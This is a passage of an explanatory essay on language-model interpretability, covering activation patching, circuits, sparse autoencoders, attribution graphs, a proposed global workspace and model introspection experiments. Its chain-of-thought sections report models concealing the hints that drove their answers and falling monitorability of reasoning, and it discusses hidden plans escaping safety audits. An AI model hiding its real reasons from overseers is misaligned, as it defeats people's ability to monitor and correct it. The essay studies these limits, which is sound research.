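| Both heads are necessary | Has little effect | Destroys the answer |

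A researcher who used only one direction could miss both heads.

The result also depends on how the prompt was altered. In this example both prompts contain the same two names, so the experiment finds components that represent who gives the drink. If the altered prompt used two different names, the experiment would also find components that only represent which names appear. A patched run also combines activations that might never occur together with real text, so the model may respond unusually.

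### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a form of patching to find the circuit for such sentences in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple method is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

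Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent on the task, presumably because the right name also had to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

Wang's group worked backwards from the answer. They replaced each head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change affect the final scores only directly, not through other heads. They call this path patching. After finding the heads that directly affect the answer, they looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. They found 26 heads of seven types.

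| Type of head | Role in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous-token and induction heads (two types) | Detect the repetition by a different route |
| Inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
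| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

The researchers also tested what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' output with output from sentences that put the first "John" in a different position. This lowered the score almost as much as patching the inhibition heads. But output from sentences with another repeated name in the same positions had hardly any effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is.

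When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit still produced 87 per cent of the full model's score difference. If the circuit selects the name that occurs only once, mentioning Mary a second time should make the model fail. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher score 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

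The explanation covers only the attention heads. When the researchers removed all the feed-forward steps after the first layer, which they had otherwise left intact, the model could no longer do the task. The study does not show what those steps contribute.

### Backup heads and rival circuits

When Wang's group removed all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent. Eight other heads took over their function, although some had behaved quite differently before. Someone relying on removal alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

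People can also recover abilities after brain damage, but usually over weeks or months. GPT-2 compensated within a single run, without further training. Wang and colleagues suspect this ability comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part.

Backup heads make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. The researchers tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit included everything relevant, both should perform equally well. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

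A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. However, the smaller circuit did much worse in the simpler removal tests. Two different circuits can therefore reproduce the same behaviour, and researchers need further interventions to choose between them.

Further interventions may not be enough to settle on one explanation of a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and co-authors trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and more than one algorithm that passed the usual causal tests. Several explanations may be useful if they all predict what the model will do, but having several is more of a problem when they disagree about new prompts, which are the ones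 a safety researcher cares about.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

One attention head can do several unrelated jobs, and because of superposition a single number in an activation vector may belong to many features. Researchers therefore often want to intervene on a feature rather than a head. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the features without labels. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

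f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

W, b, D and c are learned, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how strongly it counts.

The penalty matters because the same vector can have several reconstructions. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the vector (1, 0) could mean French text at strength 1, or French at strength 2 with code and chess at strength 1 each, because the extra parts cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the simpler one. The penalty also introduces a small error. With French at strength 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095. Their total, 0.0975, is slightly less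 than the total of 0.1 at the correct strength of 1, so the autoencoder will tend to underestimate strengths.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and can then test the name by changing the feature's activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and co-authors at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images. When they raised its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a result at such an extreme setting is weak evidence about the feature's role in ordinary text.

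Sparse autoencoders have been disappointing as practical tools. In 2025, Lewis Smith and co-authors at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers based on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests from new sources, and said their team would lower the priority of autoencoder research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and co-authors, compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders.

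These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because a researcher with labelled examples already knows what to look for. An autoencoder could still help find a property nobody had thought of, but the features it finds depend partly on the random seed used in training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30 per cent of the features matched. Barez and colleagues list other known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that split into several narrower ones.

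### Attribution graphs and the rhyme study

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding activations. Its 30 million features are easier to interpret than the model's original units.

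For each prompt, the researchers combined the transcoder with the model's actual attention patterns and added terms to correct the transcoder's errors. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. They removed the weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand.

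The graph describes a substitute for the model, so it only provides hypotheses. The researchers tested these by changing features in the real model. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" produced a graph in which "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" led to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but not those for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes at once.

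The same method gave an account of how this model adds. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. The features for "ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" were also active in a list of journal references, where the model had to derive a year from a volume number. Replacing them with the features for "ends in 9" plus "ends in 9" changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore used the same features for addition in a very different kind of text.

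The rhyme study tested whether a model that writes one token at a time can prepare a word several tokens ahead. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model was considering rhymes before it began the second line, not only when it reached the last word.

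Lindsey's group suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". The features also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. The same kind of intervention at other tokens did not change the last word.

The researchers then injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model reportedly ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One successful example ends in "hare", so the count apparently included close synonyms. The injected word did not have to rhyme with the first line. After a line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote one ending in "verdant green". The experiment is good evidence that the features can steer a whole line towards a word. The evidence that the model plans without intervention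 is narrower, because the researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those show only a small fraction of what the model computed. The graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they can't show steps that work by changing those patterns. One crucial step seemed to work this way when the model found the opposite of "small" in French.

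### Language-selective units and the microprocessor problem

Theories from cognitive science can suggest which components to change. In the human brain, a network of regions responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and damage to it impairs language. Neuroscientists find this network in each person by comparing brain activity for the two. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) applied the same comparison to 18 language models and selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences.

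Removing the units selected as specialised for language severely impaired the models on language tests, while removing the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. Using similar comparisons, the researchers found units specialised in reasoning or social understanding in some models but not in others.

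Random units are a fairly weak control, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be important for processing any text. Neuroscientists prefer a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs language but not arithmetic, and damage to another does the reverse. With both results, they can rule out that one task is simply easier to disrupt.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) showed that even precise lesions can mislead. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose design is completely known. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Slightly under half of the removals had no effect, about as many stopped all three games, and some stopped only one.

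Each transistor in the chip performs a small general function, which one game may need when another doesn't. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that the chip has transistors for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording's other analyses, such as measuring correlations between transistors, also revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip works.

This objection applies more to AlKhamissi's experiment than to activation patching. Removing a unit shows that a task needs it, but the unit could have many different functions. Replacing the activations for "Texas" with those for "California" tests a specific claim about what they represent, because only one new answer fits. Researchers can also test their methods on systems they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did. In 2023, David Lindner and co-authors released Tracr, a program that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer.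 If a method can't recover the original code from such a transformer, researchers have little reason to trust it on a model whose weights came from training.

### A global workspace in Claude?

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the observation that most processing in the brain is unconscious. Specialised systems work in parallel, and only a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where every system can use it. People can report this information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

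In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have something similar. They used the Jacobian lens to list the tokens that the activations favour. Each token has its own direction, and the researchers called whatever they could build from a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, the J-space.

Their main intervention swaps the amounts of two concepts in an activation. If the activation contains 3 units of the direction for "spider" and 0.5 units of the direction for "ant", the swap makes it 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the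 time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "fight" and "light" at an early stage also changed a planned rhyme and the word before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

The researchers tested whether a swap would work just as well with any direction that represents the concept. They derived a direction for each hidden concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

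| What the researchers swapped | Share of 90 questions with the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the inside part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the outside part has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

The theory also predicts that a model can use one piece of information for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

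The most informative experiment compared how the model used the same fact in different tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages. The model evidently had another source of information about the language, which it could use to write but not to answer questions. If the change had merely damaged the model, its writing would probably have been affected too.

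Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token showed this effect more broadly. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. Sonnet 4.5 also lost much less of its mathematical ability when it could write out the intermediate steps.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work and published their responses. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who have an interest in the result because they developed the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They also list differences from the brain. Brain activity sustains itself in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. People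 can hold only three or four items in mind, while the J-space has about 25 active directions, although later analyses suggest that these belong to about six coherent ideas.

Dehaene and Naccache's main doubt was about ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. Gurnee's group responded by feeding the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The two neuroscientists still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

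Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate several claims that the word "workspace" combines. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for reasoning and report, but consider it unproven that these representations form a unified system with shared rules for what gets in. They point out that the lens selects directions by their influence on the output, so it would be unsurprising if those directions had unusually wide effects, even if each worked by a separate mechanism.

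Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, and reproduced the main results. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but takes no position on whether it resembles a global workspace. This distinction seems right, because the swaps are direct evidence for the working memory, while the comparison with the brain also depends on features that transformers lack or that nobody has tested yet. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

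### How much of a frontier model can researchers explain?

In 2026, researchers can explain some of the steps behind some of a frontier model's answers, but they can't fully explain even one long answer. They also have no agreed way to express their progress as a percentage. One of the few published figures is that attribution graphs succeed on about a quarter of prompts. That figure was measured on a small commercial model from 2024 and depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

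We can't get such a percentage from the J-space either. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but that figure doesn't measure its importance, which depends on the task. The J-space was crucial for naming an author but irrelevant for continuing a Spanish text. Most of what lies outside it remains unexplained, and Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know how information enters the J-space.

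These gaps matter most when researchers look for something harmful and don't find it. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to help suggest hypotheses in safety audits, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms, and says that practically no existing technique avoids this. A swap showing that a hidden plan caused an answer is good evidence of the plan. But a plan could still exist when the lens shows nothing suspicious, because it may involve a concept that has no single token or a computation that never enters the J-space.

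## What models say about their own reasoning

Researchers can also look for a hidden plan more directly, by asking a model why it gave an answer or by reading what it wrote while working on the answer. Psychologists have collected similar reports from people for over a century and have found that some are much more reliable than others.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people give good evidence about their thinking when they say aloud what is already in their short-term memory as they work on a task. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in their head might say "340", then "68", then "408". Speaking may slow them down, but it shouldn't change their method much. People are less reliable when they report steps that never reached their short-term memory, when they report long afterwards, or when they have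 to explain why they did something, since explaining often means guessing at a cause.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples of people guessing wrongly about the reasons for their own behavior. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

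Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with those of observers who knew only the situation. The two groups often gave the same reasons, so participants apparently used common-sense theories about why people do things rather than observing their own thinking. Even a correct explanation is therefore weak evidence of self-observation if an outsider could have guessed it.

### Text that the model computes with

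A chain of thought resembles a think-aloud report because the model writes it before the answer. But a person can usually stop talking and keep multiplying, whereas a language model uses the text to compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so writing down "340" lets the model use that result in a later step it might not have reached otherwise. Bau told Mounk that models learn in training to write things down halfway through because this helps them solve more problems.

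A researcher can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. If she replaces "340" with "350" and the model answers 418, the written number affected the answer. If the model still answers 408, it may have corrected the mistake or computed the product in some other way.

Text can be useful to the model without being clear to a reader. According to Bau, models switch between English, Chinese and other languages unless developers train them to write readably, and they may use ordinary words in unusual ways. He also warns that training a model not to write offensive or biased text may remove the bias from its chain of thought but not from its decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in the monitorability of its newest model's reasoning, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading it.

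### Planted hints

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. Researchers usually don't know what that was, so they introduce a cause themselves, much as Nisbett and Wilson used the position of the stockings.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and co-authors tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and gave other reasons for their choice. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

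Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors tested two models that had such training. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and examined the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

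These figures suggest that a chain of thought is better for confirming a suspicion than for dismissing one. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25 per cent of the time when the hint decided its answer and 1 per cent of the time when it didn't. If the model mentions the hint, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 / 0.01, so the odds that the hint decided the answer rise 25-fold. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.99, or about 0.76, so the odds fall by only about a quarter.

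The experiments probably underestimate how much a chain of thought reveals about a model's reasoning on difficult problems. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down some of the steps.

### An explanation of addition

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it doesn't need the explanation to reach the answer. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, for example, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the group found that it had combined an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit.

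This explanation would correctly describe how many schoolchildren add, and it must appear many times in the training text. Few people have written about the method the model used. The model could have learned its explanation from textbooks while doing addition by a method that gradient descent found, with nothing in training to make the two agree.

The model might have treated the question as a request for a standard explanation. But its attribution graph showed no sign of the carrying it described, so the explanation could be correct as a way to do the calculation and still not show how the model did it.

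### Can a model predict itself better than an observer can?

*Agentic Large Language Models* frames the question as one of privileged access, which a model has if it can learn something about its own states that an observer with the same behavioural data can't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model did, though both had trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour.

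However, the models had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would change their answers. For some properties of longer responses, they did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. Binder's group suggests that the models predict their behaviour by simulating what they would write, which would be too hard for long responses.

Another problem with comparing two models is that model A may predict itself better than model B predicts A simply because A is more similar to itself than B is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore took similarity between models into account. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights on minimal pairs. Some of these models differed from each other only in their random seed.

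For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured a model's direct preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two. They then asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model can access its own knowledge, these answers should match its direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

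The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's direct preferences, but there was no statistically significant extra benefit when the two were the same model. Asking a model and measuring its preferences directly both usually identified the grammatical sentence, yet the two methods agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Hu and Levy had found a similar disagreement in older models. Song's experiment can't rule out a small advantage, or self-knowledge about matters other than language.

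Post-training can give models some knowledge of themselves. Song and colleagues describe work by Betley and co-authors in which models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure. In a 2025 study, Plunkett and co-authors trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features, and the models could report how much weight they gave each feature. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense. But they might have learned facts about their habits during training, as people can know that they are impatient without noticing it each time.

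### Inserting a concept

To test whether a model can report a state while it is in that state, a researcher has to know what the state is. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by creating the state himself, using a method called concept injection. He first published the experiments in October 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method.

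To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. While it read the question and wrote its answer, he changed the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

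Injecting a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", so it could name the concept without detecting anything. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently claimed to detect a thought before it wrote the word, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but that is far below its success rate.

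Injection might have made the model say yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. In another control, he invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention an injected concept such as bread without claiming to have detected it. The success rate was 18 per cent in 50 trials.

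In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model reported no injected thought but then mentioned a calm ocean. When the injection was very strong, models lost track of the question and wrote only about the concept. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

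Another experiment tested whether a model could recall what it had been about to write. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into an unrelated conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It apparently used its earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether it had meant to write the word.

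### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But the models named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time.

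The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. The models seemed to detect that something had changed and then fill in a typical noun, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants supplied a plausible reason.

When the injection stopped just before the answer, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but the model named the concept much less often. This suggests that many correct names come from the injected vector pushing the model towards the word, rather than from the process that detects the injection.

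The controls also showed that Qwen tended to say yes. At many layers, it was just as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent of coherent answers. It claimed to detect its own injection more often than it said yes to either of these, so the bias doesn't explain the whole result, but a high detection rate can still be misleading.

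*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. By default, some of the model's features favour the answer "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these "no" features, making "yes" more likely. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

The model's detections can't all be explained more simply by concept vectors that happen to point in a single direction favouring "yes". Reversing such a vector should favour "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them, first one way round and then the other. In 23 per cent of pairs, both versions triggered detection.

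A model's ability to detect an injection depends heavily on post-training. Without post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 could first tell the difference after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

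The prompt also matters, but its effect varies between models. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy on a test of earlier injections from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The same document helped a Qwen model.

### Injected thought or unusual input?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's test can't distinguish detecting changed activations from detecting anything unusual. Every trial with changed activations in his experiment was also unusual, so a model could succeed either way. They added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

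Lindsey's basic result replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models also often classified the prompt manipulation as an injected thought. When the researchers added "manipulated through text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This weakens the claim that the models monitor their activations specifically. Their reports could still have an internal basis, because the prompt also changes the activations, and a general detector of unusual states would still be an internal process. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent a fact about its own state. A simple program could print "my activations have changed" whenever the activation values grew too large, and often be right, without representing anything about itself.

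Asking a model where a change occurred is a stricter test than asking whether one occurred. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers alter the activations for one of several sentences and ask the model which one it was. With ten sentences, a model that detects only that something is odd will pick the right one 10 per cent of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar task and identifies internal components that affect which position the model reports.

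Smaller models have done badly even on the basic question. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights in several ways and asked the models whether anything had changed. For pairs of one altered and one unaltered run, the models' answers pointed to the altered run 50.07 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

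Linear probes detected the change with accuracies of 75 and 95.8 per cent in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, so the models' activations did contain the information. One Qwen model always gave the same answer to the question, but expressed less confidence in it after a real change. The difference from Lindsey's results may come from model size, the kind of change or the prompts. Lindsey's success rates were highest for the most capable models he tested, so Ferrara's result is weak evidence about frontier models.

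### Checks on a self-report

Researchers can use a self-report as evidence if they have ruled out other ways the model could have produced it. Ferrara combined several of the necessary controls, though he fully matched the random changes to the real ones in only one of his eight models.

| Other explanation for the report | Check |
|---|---|
| The model tends to say yes | Ask when nothing has changed, and ask similar questions whose answer is no |
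| Anyone could infer it from the text | See whether another model, ideally a near-twin, gives the same report from the same text |
| Any disturbance would have the same effect | Make random changes that disrupt the model equally, and manipulate the prompt |
| The model read its own earlier output | Ask before it has written anything |
| The model gave a standard explanation | Change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it |

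The second check also applies to tests that seem to require access to activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input did at least as well as the models. When the labels were independent of the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

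*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions a dispute about whether a model introspects when it infers its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks the model's tokens. The temperature affects what the model writes, which in turn affects its report. But if another model could work out the setting from the same text, the first model hasn't shown any special access to its own temperature.

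A report that passes every check is still evidence only about the kind of state the researchers tested. A model that can detect an injected concept may be unable to report whether a hint influenced it. For practical uses, developers could train models to report particular states and then test those reports. Ferrara trained one model to report his interventions, and it correctly classified all 100 unaltered runs and all 100 altered runs, which used directions it hadn't seen in training. Singh and colleagues point out that such training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one. This matters for whether models introspect without such training, but less to a developer who only needs a reliable warning.

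### Self-reports and consciousness

These checks test whether information about an internal state reaches the model's report, as the level of petrol in a car's tank reaches the fuel gauge. They don't test whether the model has experiences, a question Lindsey explicitly leaves open. He also warns that when a model adds that an injected thought feels intense or intrusive, it may be making up these details, since its training text is full of people describing their thoughts.

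Theories differ on whether introspection matters for consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists think the two are closely related, while others consider introspection an elaborate illusion. Lederman and Mahowald point out that under the higher-order thought theory, introspective access may be enough for conscious experience. They take no position on whether detecting an injection is the right kind of access.

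*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows why researchers should keep the questions separate. Researchers injected what they call a pain state, a pattern of activations that changed a model's behaviour. They could still read the state from the activations where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without such training, the model reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. This is a clear result about reporting, but it can't show whether the model felt anything, because neither the label "pain" nor the lack of a report measures experience.
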